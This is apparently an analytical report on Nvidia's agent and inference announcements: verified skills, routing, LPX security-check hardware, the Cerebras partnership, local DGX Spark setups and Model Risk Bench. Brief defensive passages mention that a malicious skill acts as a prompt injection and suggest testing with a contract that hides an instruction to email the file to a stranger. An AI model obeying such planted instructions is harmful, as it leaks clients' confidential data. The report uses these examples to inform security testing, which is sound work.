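Writing tokens ten times as fast would save 90 seconds of the four minutes. Avoiding ten unnecessary steps would save 60 seconds and give the agent fewer chances to make an error. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the agent never corrects a mistake, a 40-step run succeeds 67% of the time and a 30-step run succeeds 74% of the time.

The table's share for writing seems realistic, judging by Nvidia's own figures. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard Deliver Faster, Smarter, More Efficient*, Briski (2026) says that one of the company's small models writes up to four times as fast as its rivals and finishes agents' tasks 30% faster as a result. By Amdahl's law, writing must have taken roughly 30 to 40% of the rivals' task time.

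### What a verified skill contains

An agent skill is a package of instructions for a particular kind of task. Its main file usually begins with a name and a short description. The agent loads these at the start, and loads the rest only when the description fits the task. A skill for cuOpt might explain when to use the library and how to describe the vans and orders to it, with a working example and a list of common mistakes.

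The team behind each Nvidia product maintains its skills. Before publishing a skill, Nvidia scans it for security risks, signs it digitally and adds a "skill card" that lists the skill's owner, the other software it needs and its known limitations. The scan is important because an agent follows the text of a skill, so a malicious skill is a prompt injection. The signature lets users confirm that nobody has altered the files since Nvidia signed them, but not that the advice in them is good.

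By August, Nvidia had tested more than 300 skills for over 30 products. The skills work with agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and users can install them from Nvidia's catalogue with one command, `npx skills add nvidia/skills`. Choosing only the few a job needs is better, because an agent may load the wrong skill and do worse than it would with none.

### What "60% more accuracy" was measured on

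Nvidia claims that verified skills help agents perform tasks "with 60% more accuracy". The usual meaning is a relative gain, which takes an agent from 50% correct to 80%. The phrase could also mean 60 percentage points, or 60% fewer errors, and the results would be very different:

| Correct without the skill | 60% more, relative | 60 points more | 60% fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 70% | 64% |
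| 50% | 80% | Impossible | 80% |
| 90% | Impossible | Impossible | 96% |

The share of tasks an agent gets right can rise by 60% in relative terms only if it starts at 62.5% or lower, so the claim implies a weak starting point.

The best published evidence comes from SkillEvaluator, Nvidia's open-source test program. It gives an agent the same task twice, once with the skill and once without, in separate sandboxes and with the same model and grading rules. Nvidia ran these tests with Claude Code and Codex and published the average scores out of 100 in August:

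| Score | Without the skill | With the skill | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the answer | 46 | 87 | 89% |
| Loading the right skill at the right time | 42 | 82 | 95% |
| Reaching the goal by the expected steps | 39 | 78 | 100% |
| Avoiding wasted steps | 43 | 78 | 81% |
| Security | 97 | 98 | 1% |
| Average of all five | 53.4 | 84.6 | 58% |

The 60% figure may come from the average in the last row, although Nvidia does not say so in its post on the tests. If it does, "accuracy" is the wrong word, since the average includes security and efficiency. The gain in correctness alone was larger.

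These gains apply to the specialised tasks with Nvidia's products that each skill was written for. They are little evidence of how skills would affect an agent that answers customers' letters. The gain varied much more between products than between the two agents, ranging from about 2 points to 46 across products. Nvidia tested 85% of the skills with only one attempt per task and gave no confidence intervals, so a buyer should not rely on the score of a single skill. Two of the five scores also partly measure whether the agent used the skill, which an agent without it could not do.

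Skills do not always save money either. In one test, a skill for reducing memory use on Nvidia's Jetson computers cut the number of tokens from 617,306 to 142,540. A skill for installing cuOpt more than doubled the token count, from 25,227 to 55,582.

Nvidia compares an agent that has the skill with one that doesn't, but a company could also paste the product's documentation into the prompt. K-Dense compared skills with that method in about 830 runs, using ten skills for Nvidia's biology software and three sizes of Claude model. For single calls to a tool, agents with skills succeeded no more often than agents with the full documentation. But they cost less to run, chose the right tool more often and were more reliable, especially with weaker models or several tools in a row. A company that already gives its agents good documentation can therefore expect a smaller gain in accuracy than Nvidia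 reports.

In *What Are Agent Skills?*, Nvidia recommends testing each skill by running the same task with and without it. A third run with the documentation in the prompt would show whether the skill is worth maintaining.

### Sending easy steps to small models

Many of an agent's steps are simple. In the delivery example, a small model could sort the orders by district, while a larger one works out why the plan breaks a driver's limit. Routing software chooses a model for each step. In August, Nvidia released NeMo Switchyard, an open-source library for this routing. Developers can use it with open and closed models and change its rules to favour quality, speed or cost.

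At the conference, Nvidia announced Nemotron 3.5 Decision, a small model that can make such choices. It has 8 billion parameters and open weights, and is due in mid-December, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Plans to Release Eight-Billion-Parameter Decision Model in Mid-December* (2026). It can classify documents, select tools and models, and pass difficult requests to a larger model or a person. At 8 bits per weight, it would need about 8 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the memory on one RTX Pro 6000 card.

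It is a decision model, a new type of model that gives a single choice with probabilities instead of writing text. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (Martindale, 2026) compares it to Jev, a decision model from Typesafe AI. A company can use the probabilities to set a threshold. For example, it could send a step to the small model only if the decision model puts the chance of success there above 95%.

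The possible savings are easy to work out. Let *p* be the share of spending that moves to the small model, *r* the small model's price as a fraction of the large one's, and *e* the share of the moved work that the large model has to redo. Compared with using the large model for everything, the bill is

bill = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *r* + *p* × *e*.

If an agent sends 80% of its equally long calls to a model at a tenth of the large model's price and none fails, the bill falls to 28% of the original (0.2 + 0.08). If the large model has to redo one in ten of those calls, the bill rises to 36%. Even if half need redoing, it is 68%, though the agent also loses time.

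Mistakes that nobody notices are more expensive. Suppose the large model costs 10 cents per call. Routing then cuts the bill for 1,000 calls from $100 to $28, saving $72. If two of the 800 calls to the small model cause errors that each take $50 of an engineer's time to fix, the company loses money. Routing therefore suits steps whose results software can check, such as code with tests, better than steps where errors may stay hidden.

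The 28% also assumes that easy calls cost as much as hard ones. Easy calls are often shorter, and if they account for only half the spending, the bill falls to 55%. Switching models in the middle of a task also adds to the bill, because one model generally cannot use another's key-value cache, so the new model has to process the whole history first.

Nvidia's figures are more optimistic. Briski reports that in internal tests Switchyard matched the accuracy of a leading model and cut the cost of a task to nearly a third of what Anthropic's Opus 4.8 cost alone. TechRadar's *Nvidia wants to stop AI costs skyrocketing with its new software router* reports that Nvidia claims a 74% saving. If the small model costs a tenth as much, saving 74% would require moving about 82% of the spending to it, with no repeated work. This is possible for an agent with many routine steps. Before relying on the claimed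 saving, a company should route a sample of its own past tasks and calculate the cost at current prices.

### Checking every action with Groq 3 LPX

Security companies want models to judge the actions that OpenShell's rules allow, such as an email to a permitted address. Nvidia (2026) describes a "watchdog" that would check users' prompts, requests to outside models, the replies, and every tool call before it runs. A single session could need tens or hundreds of checks.

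Delays from an agent's checks add up quickly. Blanco (2026), in *Cloudflare lanza Clef, su modelo de decisión open source*, gives median times of 209 milliseconds for Clef, the network company Cloudflare's open decision model, and 524 for Jev. These are Cloudflare's own measurements. At those speeds, 100 checks in a row take 21 seconds with Clef and 52 with Jev. If the checks were 20 times as fast, all 100 would take one to three seconds. Some checks can run while the agent does other work, but a tool call has to wait for its check to finish, since an agent cannot take back an email it has sent.

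Hart (2026) argues in *Groq 3 LPX Cuts AI Threat Detection 20x Faster* that a delay of a few hundred milliseconds gives attackers an opening. That is true if the agent acts while the security check is still running. If the agent waits for the result, a slow check delays the agent but does not make it less safe. The danger is that developers will then skip checks to keep the agent fast.

Groq 3 LPX, Nvidia's hardware for this work, uses language processing units (LPUs), a type of chip that came from the company Groq. LPX has been in full production since August, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*. A data-centre GPU keeps a model's weights in separate memory chips next to the processor. An LPU keeps them in memory on the processor itself, which is much faster but holds far less. Operators therefore have to spread a model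 over many LPUs, and each LPX rack has 256.

Check times are also more predictable on LPUs than on GPUs. A GPU schedules much of its work while it runs, so a request may have to wait for others. For LPUs, a compiler sets in advance when each chip performs each operation and passes on the result. Nvidia says 95% of checks take at most 2% longer than the median. On a system with less regular timing, an agent that makes 100 checks will almost certainly encounter several slow ones.

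#### What "up to 20x" was measured against

Nvidia says that CrowdStrike, Cisco, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and TrendAI have seen their security models run up to 20 times as fast on the LPX as on "existing systems". Its technical post describes the systems used for comparison as common hardware in the cybersecurity industry. Neither description identifies a particular GPU. 杨 (2026), in *英伟达在华盛顿GTC发布多项突破*, and Hart both report that the figure refers to the processing of input. It does not mean that the LPX writes text 20 times as fast, but processing input is nearly all the work for a decision model, which reads a long text and gives one short result.

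An automatic summary at the top of Nvidia's post lists results for individual models:

| Model | Gain over the comparison system |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 11 times lower median delay; 26 times lower for the slowest 5% (95th percentile) |
| ModernBERT | About 17 times lower delay |
| Clef 27B, with inputs of about 8,000 and 16,000 tokens | About 30 times as fast |

The last result is higher than the "up to 20x" in Nvidia's own text, so the summary may mix different measurements. The size of the systems matters more, since a full rack of 256 chips may be faster than a server with a few GPUs partly because it is much larger. A buyer would need to know the model and number of GPUs Nvidia used, how many checks each system handled at once, and what a million checks cost on each.

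The companies listed include CrowdStrike, which Hart reports is still evaluating the LPX, and Fortinet, which says it plans to use it. Hart also reports that the 20x figure came from Nvidia's tests and that nobody has published an independent benchmark.

Making checks faster does not make them more accurate. If a model wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, an agent that takes 100 harmless actions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A company should measure false alarms and missed attacks before it pays for faster checks. It also has to decide what happens after an alarm. CrowdStrike's "AI Kill Switch", which now works with OpenShell, can stop one agent without stopping other work that depends on it.

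A company with a few dozen agents can run a small decision model on a GPU it already has and see whether the delay is acceptable. It probably doesn't need a rack for this. The LPX makes more sense for a security provider that checks the agents of thousands of customers.

### Splitting an answer between Nvidia and Cerebras

Cerebras, an American chip company, makes each of its processors from a whole silicon wafer, while other manufacturers cut each wafer into many chips. On 1 December, Nvidia and Cerebras announced a multi-year partnership to run the two stages of inference on different machines. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs from the generation before Rubin, processes the prompt, and Cerebras's CS-3 generates the answer. Nvidia's open-source software Dynamo coordinates the two machines.

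A calculation for one user shows why this can help. It assumes a model with 30 billion weights of one byte each and a prompt of 20,000 tokens. Each second, the GPU can perform 5,000 trillion operations and fetch 8 terabytes of data, roughly like one GPU in the GB300 rack. Each weight takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition.

| | Reading the whole prompt | Writing one token |
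|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.24 s | 0.000012 s |
| Fetching the weights | 0.004 s | 0.004 s |

While the GPU processes the prompt, arithmetic takes nearly all the time. When it generates tokens, it spends about 300 times as long fetching weights as calculating, which limits it to about 270 tokens a second. Cerebras's wafer has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory with a stated bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes a second. Fetching the weights from that memory would take less than two millionths of a second, so other delays would limit its speed.

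Processing prompts on the wafer as well would waste its scarce fast memory, since GPUs already process them efficiently. Operators can also switch the GPUs to other jobs when few prompts arrive.

#### Moving the model's working memory

The wafer cannot start writing the answer until it receives the key-value cache from the GPUs. According to Faisal's *Nvidia and Cerebras Team Up to Split AI Inference in Two* (2026), a Cerebras program called KVPortal runs on the Nvidia side and sends the cache over Ethernet. It uses remote direct memory access, in which a network card copies data straight into another machine's memory without involving that machine's CPU. Any network delay therefore delays the answer, as GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) points out.

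If the cache takes 100 kilobytes per token, the 20,000-token prompt produces a 2-gigabyte cache, which a connection of 400 gigabits a second moves in 0.04 seconds. If the CS-3 then writes 2,000 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes about 0.8 seconds in total, compared with 4 seconds on the GPU alone. A 20-token tool call takes 0.29 seconds with the split and 0.32 seconds on the GPU alone, so the split hardly helps. It is most useful for models that write long chains of reasoning or a lot of code.

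An agent's history grows with every step. At 100,000 tokens the cache is 10 gigabytes, and sending all of it from the GPUs to the wafer system takes 0.2 seconds, or 8 seconds if repeated at each of 40 steps. If the wafer system still has the earlier part, the GPUs need to send only the new part. Dynamo considers existing caches when it assigns work, but a customer should test how well this works when many agents share the system.

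#### What is available, and when

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 with CS-3, in Cerebras's cloud | By the end of 2026 |
| GB300 NVL72 with CS-3, in customers' data centres | First installations have begun |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, with Cerebras CS-4 and CS-5 | 2027 |
| Use of Nvidia's NVLink Fusion connection and MGX rack design | Under study, no date |

Nvidia and Cerebras promise more tokens per megawatt, but Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) notes that they have published no benchmarks or power figures and named no customers. Nvidia places the system in the "premium range" of the market, so a company should expect to pay more per token and consider whether its users would notice the difference. A company can test this most cheaply by renting the system in Cerebras's cloud.

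The partnership also overlaps with Nvidia's own products. Peddie (2026), in *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job*, recalls that the two companies once offered rival approaches to AI computing. Like Cerebras's wafer, Nvidia's LPX keeps weights in memory on the chip and is sold for inference. A customer who needs very fast answers should ask for a test of both with the same model, prompt length and number of users.

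## Running agents and open models on local machines

A four-person law firm wants an agent that searches its clients' contracts and drafts letters, but the clients forbid the firm to send their documents to an AI company. The firm could instead run an open model on a machine in its own office. It would need the machine, a model that fits on it, and software that lets an agent use the model. In Washington, Nvidia announced models and software for this kind of setup, and the machines were already on sale.

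### The machines

RTX Spark is a chip for Windows PCs that combines an Nvidia GPU with an Arm CPU. Laptops with the chip are available from six manufacturers, including Dell, Lenovo and Microsoft (Rastogi, 2026, *Thin, Light and Built for Everything*). Compact desktops from ASUS, Dell and MSI followed on 18 November (Walker, 2026, *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now*).

DGX Spark is a small Linux computer for developers, with fast network ports for linking several together. Dell and others sell their own versions, often named after its GB10 chip. DGX Station is a much more powerful workstation, with a GPU from the same generation as those in Nvidia's GB300 racks.

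In both Spark lines, the CPU and GPU share one pool of memory. A model can use most of the 128 gigabytes in the larger versions, while a gaming graphics card typically has 16 to 32. The operating system, the browser and the agent's tools also use this memory.

| Machine | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Price | Largest models at 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX Spark laptop or compact desktop | Up to 128 GB | Probably close to DGX Spark, judging by tests | Under $6,000 for an ASUS desktop | About 120 billion parameters with 128 GB |
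| DGX Spark, 64 GB | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | From $4,999 | About 70 billion |
| DGX Spark, 128 GB | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | Above $4,999 | About 120 billion |
| Eight linked DGX Sparks | 1,024 GB | 273 GB/s each | Over $40,000 with a switch | About 800 billion |
| DGX Station | About 750 GB, of which 250 GB is fast GPU memory | About 7,000 GB/s for the fast part | By quotation | About 280 billion in the fast part |

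The worldwide memory shortage has pushed up prices. Nvidia responded in October with a 64-gigabyte DGX Spark, which differs from the larger version only in memory, according to Kampman's *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* (2026). In June, the research firm Signal65's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Case Study* (2026) put the cost of a DGX Spark at less than $600 per person if eight people share it, which implies a price below $4,800. Split the same way, even the 64-gigabyte version now costs $625 per person.

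Reviewers like the RTX Spark machines for AI but do not recommend them to everyone. Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* concludes that the laptop is impressive at local AI but weaker at games. Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Nvidia's RTX Spark mini PC* calls the desktop "brilliant" but says most people don't need to pay extra for AI.

### Will the model fit?

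As on a server, a model needs room for its weights and for working memory, mostly the key-value cache:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory.

In one of its setup guides, NVIDIA recommends Nemotron 3.5 Super VL for a single DGX Spark. The model has 124.5 billion parameters, so at 8 bits per parameter its weights take 124.5 gigabytes and leave almost no memory for the rest of the system. At 4 bits, they should take about 62 gigabytes.

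Real 4-bit files are larger than the rule predicts, because developers keep some layers at higher precision and store scaling factors with the weights:

| Model | Parameters | Size by the rule at 4 bits | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 billion | 13 GB | About 20 GB |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 297 GB | About 393 GB |
| GLM 5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | About 470 GB |

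A buyer should therefore add 25 to 50%. With 30% added, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL needs about 81 gigabytes, which leaves 47 gigabytes free on the larger DGX Spark. If the cache takes 100 kilobytes per token, four agents with histories of 100,000 tokens would use 40 of those 47 gigabytes. The smaller DGX Spark cannot hold this model even without the added 30%. According to Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026), StorageReview found that Dell's 64-gigabyte version kept up with the 128-gigabyte one only until its 58.8 gigabytes of usable memory ran out.

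Inference software can use the space better. vLLM (2026), an open-source project, divides the cache into small pages and assigns them as each conversation grows, so it does not have to reserve room for long answers the model never writes.

The largest model Nvidia promotes for local use is Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. At 16 bits, its weights need 1,632 gigabytes, more memory than eight DGX Sparks have. At 8 bits, they need 816 gigabytes, which leaves 26 gigabytes free on each of the eight machines. At 4 bits, the rule gives 408 gigabytes, but a realistic total is 510 to 540, which leaves about 60 gigabytes free per machine. Four machines would be too small, because they have only 512 gigabytes in total.

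### How fast will it answer?

Memory bandwidth limits how fast these machines can generate text. To run Qwen3.8-27B, a popular open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a machine must read all 27 billion weights from memory for every token. At 4 bits per weight, that is at least 13.5 gigabytes, so a DGX Spark cannot exceed about 20 tokens a second for one user without special techniques. In Nvidia's test, it reached about 12.

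Other small machines are slow with this model too. In StorageReview's tests, a $3,999.99 rival from Corsair was the fastest for a single user, at 19.8 tokens a second. ASUS's RTX Spark desktop was fastest with eight requests at once, but its total of 40 tokens a second left only five for each request. At that speed, an agent needs 50 seconds to write a 250-token command.

Mixture-of-experts models are much faster on such machines. They consist of many smaller networks, the experts, and use only a few for each token, so the machine reads only a small part of the weights at a time, though all of them have to fit in memory. Inkling 2 Mini is about the size of Qwen3.8-27B and uses 3.4 billion of its 26.4 billion weights for each token. On a GB10 machine, a developer got 101 tokens a second for one request and 196 in total for four (Anand D N (2026), in *Getting 101 tok/s from Inkling 2 Mini in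 vLLM on one GB10*). A prompt of about 32,000 tokens took 9.7 seconds to read. These results followed several days of tuning.

A gaming card can be faster still if the model fits in its memory. Nvidia says its GeForce RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes, runs Qwen3.8-27B at 131 tokens a second. That is more than ten times as fast as the DGX Spark in Nvidia's other test, although the settings differed. RigBase's *Can my rig run Inkling 2 Mini?* (2026) lists 152 tokens a second for that model on an RTX 3090, a card from 2020, with modified software. The DGX Spark's advantage is its memory capacity. The law firm should try a small model on a PC it already owns before buying a DGX Spark.

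Heavier compression can fit a larger model on fewer machines. noze's *Local inference on DGX Spark* lists DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, at 26 tokens a second on one DGX Spark and a later version at 82 tokens a second on two. At 4 bits each, the weights would need 142 gigabytes, more than one DGX Spark can hold, so the single-machine version must use fewer bits per weight on average and may be less accurate.

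### Linking up to eight DGX Sparks

Nvidia announced support for eight-machine clusters in October, and its Sync app can now set them up. According to Delgado, users can connect up to four machines directly with cables, while eight need a network switch.

The main reason is the number of ports. Each DGX Spark has two, so four machines can form a ring in which data passes through at most one other machine. In a ring of eight, some data would have to pass through three others, which adds delay. Connecting all eight directly to one another would take seven ports on each machine and 28 cables. With a switch, each machine needs only one cable to reach any other.

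#### What "over 7x" means

Nvidia says eight DGX Sparks are over seven times as fast as one. Such clusters are usually measured by their efficiency, which is the speed-up divided by the number of machines. The exact speed-up is 7.79, so the efficiency is 97.4%.

This result is for training a small language model, nanochat, from scratch. The model has 896.5 million parameters, so each machine can easily hold a full copy, train on its own share of the text, and exchange results with the others after each round. Few local users will train a model this way.

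A cluster is less efficient at writing answers. If the machines divide each layer of a model among them, they have to combine their results many times for every token, and each exchange takes time. NVIDIA (2026) measured both kinds of work:

| Work on eight machines | Speed-up over one | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Training nanochat | 7.79 | 97% |
| Writing with Qwen3.8-27B, with new communication software | 4.43 | 55% |
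| Writing with Qwen3.8-27B, without that software | 3.05 | 38% |

The cluster generated about 52 tokens a second with Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 12 on one machine. Eight separate machines, each running its own copy, would generate 96 in total. A company whose model fits on one machine is therefore better off running separate copies, unless it needs the fastest answer for a single user.

#### What users of a large model get

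Nvidia has published detailed speeds for GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model with 753 billion parameters. The last column follows from Nvidia's reading speeds.

| Users at once | Writing speed per user | Total writing speed | Time to read an 8,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 tokens/s | 31 tokens/s | 5 s |
| 4 | 21 tokens/s | 51 tokens/s | 11 s |
| 8 | 18 tokens/s | 67 tokens/s | 17 s |

The total for eight users is less than eight times 18, presumably because it includes time spent processing prompts. The test also used multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens ahead and checks them in one pass. Muse Spark Open is only slightly larger, so its speed will probably be similar.

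An output speed of about 30 tokens a second is faster than most people read, but slow for an agent that writes long programs. Processing the input adds to the wait. At 1,600 tokens a second, a history of 100,000 tokens takes about a minute to process if it is no longer in the cluster's cache.

In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta promotes a different setup, saying its model can run on two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Their combined bandwidth is 2.4 terabytes a second, slightly more than the 2.2 terabytes of eight DGX Sparks, and they need no switch. A company that doesn't need Nvidia's CUDA software should compare prices for both.

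### Is it cheaper than the cloud?

Suppose an agent reads 20 million tokens in a working day, 90% of them repeated history, and writes one million. Muse Ember, Meta's small cloud model, costs 10 cents per million tokens for new input, 0.4 cents for repeated input and 50 cents for output, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). The day's work would cost 77 cents.

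A DGX Spark running Inkling 2 Mini at the speeds above could do the same work in about three hours. It draws up to 140 watts when generating text and 40 to 45 when idle, according to user measurements collected by Classmethod. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, leaving it on all day costs about 20 cents. The next table shows how long a $4,999 machine takes to pay for itself, assuming 250 working days a year.

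| Daily cloud bill it replaces | Time to recover $4,999 |
|---|---|
| $0.77 (Muse Ember) | 35 years |
| $10 | 2 years |
| $38.50 (50 times Muse Ember) | 6 months |

The last row shows roughly what the work would cost with Muse Wonder, Meta's strongest cloud model, which costs about 50 times as much per task in Artificial Analysis's tests. But a small local model cannot replace Muse Wonder on difficult work. The savings look large when a seller compares a local model with the most expensive cloud model, but they mostly disappear when the comparison is with a cloud model of similar quality.

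The cost comparison is little better for a cluster. Muse Spark Open costs about $0.84 per benchmark task in the cloud (Aleinikov (2026), in *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3*), so $40,000 pays for about 47,600 tasks, or almost two years of work at 100 tasks per working day. To match that pace, even running day and night, the cluster could write no more than about 58,000 tokens per task. Electricity would add about $4 a day.

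A local machine makes more financial sense for a company that already has one or that keeps it busy day and night. Signal65 describes an office that uses a DGX Spark to answer questions by day and adapt a model at night. A training run of 500 steps took about 45 minutes. The saving hardly matters to the law firm, because its clients have ruled out the cloud.

### Choosing a model

| | Inkling 2 Mini | Muse Spark Open | Nemotron 4 Super |
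|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Thinking Machines Lab | Meta | Nvidia |
| Available | Since 20 November | Since 15 October | Early 2027 |
| Parameters | 26.4 billion, 3.4 billion active | 816 billion, 42 billion active | To be checked at release |
| Hardware | PC with a 24 GB graphics card, or any DGX Spark | Eight DGX Sparks or two Mac Studios | Depends on its size |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Muse Model License | To be checked at release |

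**Inkling 2 Mini** is the easiest to start with. It runs its middle layers three times for each token, which adds computation without adding weights to store. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that it solves 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the best result of any open model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Repeating layers does not improve its factual knowledge, which is no better than that of other small models. The company says the model compensates by searching the web. Web searches are a drawback for the law firm because a query can reveal what a client is working on. The firm could instead give the agent a search tool for its own documents.

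**Muse Spark Open** is much larger, and Lambert (2026) calls it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin" in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Chinese models are ahead of it on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines several tests. It scored 39 in October, compared with 45 for GLM-5.3 and 46 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to 智东西's Chinese-language report *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026). The model's licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it free, so a company should have a lawyer read them first.

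Comparing Muse Spark Open with closed models takes some care because the index seems to have changed since it was scored. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored 39 in October, but a version of it scored 33 in November. If Muse Spark Open's score fell by the same amount, it would now be about 3 points below the cheap Muse Ember and 11 below Muse Wonder, which is not the strongest closed model. Delgado's description of the cluster as "frontier-class" is therefore generous. A company could spend $40,000 on hardware and get a model no better than one it can rent for 14 cents a task.

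**Nemotron 4 Super** is for agents that work on long tasks. 杨 reports that Nvidia claims up to five times the throughput in tests of coding, mathematics and several languages. Throughput is total output for all users, so the claim does not mean that one person gets answers five times as fast, or that the answers are better. Nvidia also says a new design keeps the model efficient as its history grows, which would help on machines with limited bandwidth. A buyer who wants a Nemotron model now can use 3.5 Super VL and replace it later. Buying a machine for Nemotron 4 Super before its file size is known would be unwise.

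### Testing a model with Model Risk Bench

A company that runs an open model is responsible for checks that a cloud provider would otherwise make. Nvidia's Model Risk Bench is a set of tools for these checks, with contributions from Microsoft, Cisco, Hugging Face, MITRE, Scale AI and others. It covers cybersecurity, data protection, harmful content, bias and how a model deals with people. Companies can use the results to choose a model or train it further.

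The test should use the exact model that will run in the office. Compression to 4 bits can change a model's behaviour, and so can further training, even on harmless data. The law firm would test the compressed model with its own instructions, repeat the test after every change, and add cases such as a contract with a hidden instruction telling the agent to email the file to a stranger.

A good test result does not prove that a model is safe. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a model that passes all 300 tests of one kind could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%. An agent that faces 1,000 such situations a month might then fail ten times. The tests also don't measure what the agent can reach, so the company still needs to limit its access with OpenShell.

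### From an unopened box to a working agent

On a DGX Spark, a basic setup for one machine takes five steps:

1. **Start and update it.** The machine creates a Wi-Fi hotspot, through which the user sets it up in a browser. The first update takes 15 to 20 minutes, and Classmethod warns users not to interrupt it.
2. **Install a model server.** Nvidia's guide uses software from LM Studio. It downloads the model and answers requests from other programs at port 1234.
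3. **Connect the agent.** Enter the server's address in the agent's settings in place of a cloud provider's. Keep the port closed to the internet.
4. **Limit the agent.** Run it in OpenShell with a policy that permits the local model and only the files and services it needs.
5. **Disconnect the internet and try a real task.** If the task fails, some part of it depends on an outside service.

For a cluster, the user connects the machines and opens the Cluster Assistant in Nvidia's Sync app, which configures the network and monitors them.

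### Perplexity's and ServiceNow's desktop agents

People who want a ready-made agent can use Perplexity's Portable Computer, which launched on DGX Spark in August. It runs a specially trained version of Qwen3.8-27B on the machine and connects to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and Slack. Users can switch to a cloud model for difficult work. A company that wants the Windows beta with OpenShell should check whether it has been released and how its policy is set.

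ServiceNow makes software for managing work in large companies. Its desktop agent, Arc, also runs on OpenShell and uses Nvidia's Switchyard to choose between models. If Switchyard sends a difficult question to a cloud model, the data goes with it without the user choosing to send it. A company with confidential files should allow Arc to use only local models, or ask ServiceNow how to mark files that must stay local.

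With either product, what leaves the machine depends on the task:

| What the agent does | What stays on the machine | What goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a local file with a local model | The file, the question and the answer | Nothing |
| Asks a cloud model | Files it has not opened | The question, the history and any file contents in them |
| Searches the web | The answer it writes from the results | The search terms |
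| Uses Gmail, Drive or Slack | Its reasoning, if the model is local | Everything it writes or saves there; the provider already holds what it reads |

Walker is suitably careful in describing RTX Spark, promising privacy for "locally processed" code and files and saying that only those tasks avoid per-token charges.

### Linux on RTX Spark

RTX Spark machines come with Windows, but many AI tools appear first on Linux. Nvidia therefore announced experimental support for two Linux systems, Canonical's Ubuntu and the developer-focused Omarchy. Omarchy works only on ASUS and Dell machines so far, and Ubuntu's setup guide lists the compatible devices.

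The user first installs all Windows updates, including new firmware, then starts the computer from a USB drive with the Linux installer. ASUS laptops need further updates from the manufacturer's app. The user can keep Windows alongside Linux, but a full backup is essential because the installer changes the disk. Nvidia warns that compatibility may vary by device and task. For everyday work, a DGX Spark is safer because it comes with a supported version of Ubuntu.

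### "Own your own intelligence"

Nvidia summed up its case for open models in the slogan "own your own intelligence". Martindale puts the slogan in the context of tighter US export controls and falling prices for rented GPUs in Asia, and suggests that Nvidia now wants everyone to run models locally.

The slogan is partly right. Nobody can withdraw a model that a company has downloaded, change its behaviour overnight or raise its price. The company also decides who sees its data. For the law firm, these are good reasons to accept a weaker model. But "own" overstates a company's rights to a model like Muse Spark Open, whose use depends on Meta's licence. The hardware will also age while cloud models improve.

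Nvidia also has a clear financial interest in customers running models locally. It earns money from cloud models too, since many of them run on its GPUs, but a cloud provider can keep each GPU busy by sharing it among many customers. The DGX Spark in the cost example runs for only three hours a day. If every office buys its own machine, the same amount of work requires far more chips.

Open models do not require a new Nvidia machine. Inkling 2 Mini also runs on Macs and AMD graphics cards. For the larger Inkling 2 Small, RigBase's *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Small* lists an older Apple M3 Ultra as the fastest machine, at 31.6 tokens a second compared with 24.8 for two DGX Sparks. The comparison is rough because the compression and software differ, but it is reason enough to test the chosen model on other hardware before ordering.

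## Checking the US manufacturing plans

Nvidia's suppliers can assemble an AI rack in the United States today, but the newest chips, the fast memory and the packaging that joins them still come mainly from Asia. On 1 December, Nvidia announced that it was expanding US production with its suppliers, and repeated a plan to build up to $500 billion worth of computing infrastructure in the country. Most of the factories on its list were under way before the conference, and other companies are paying for most of them.

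### From wafer to data centre

Production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a chip factory, or fab, prints many copies of a chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, has produced chips in its first Arizona fab since late 2024. In October 2025 the two companies presented the first wafer of Blackwell GPUs made there. Vera Rubin systems are harder to make in Arizona because they also need TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process, according to a supply announcement by NVIDIA (2026). TSMC plans to introduce that process in its second Arizona fab in 2027, and until then the 3-nanometre chips have to come from Taiwan.

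A Rubin GPU also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and placed beside the processor. Nvidia has a multi-year deal for this memory with SK Hynix of South Korea. Micron is the only American company that makes it. Micron already produces other memory chips in Virginia, but does not expect the first wafers from its new Idaho fab until 2027.

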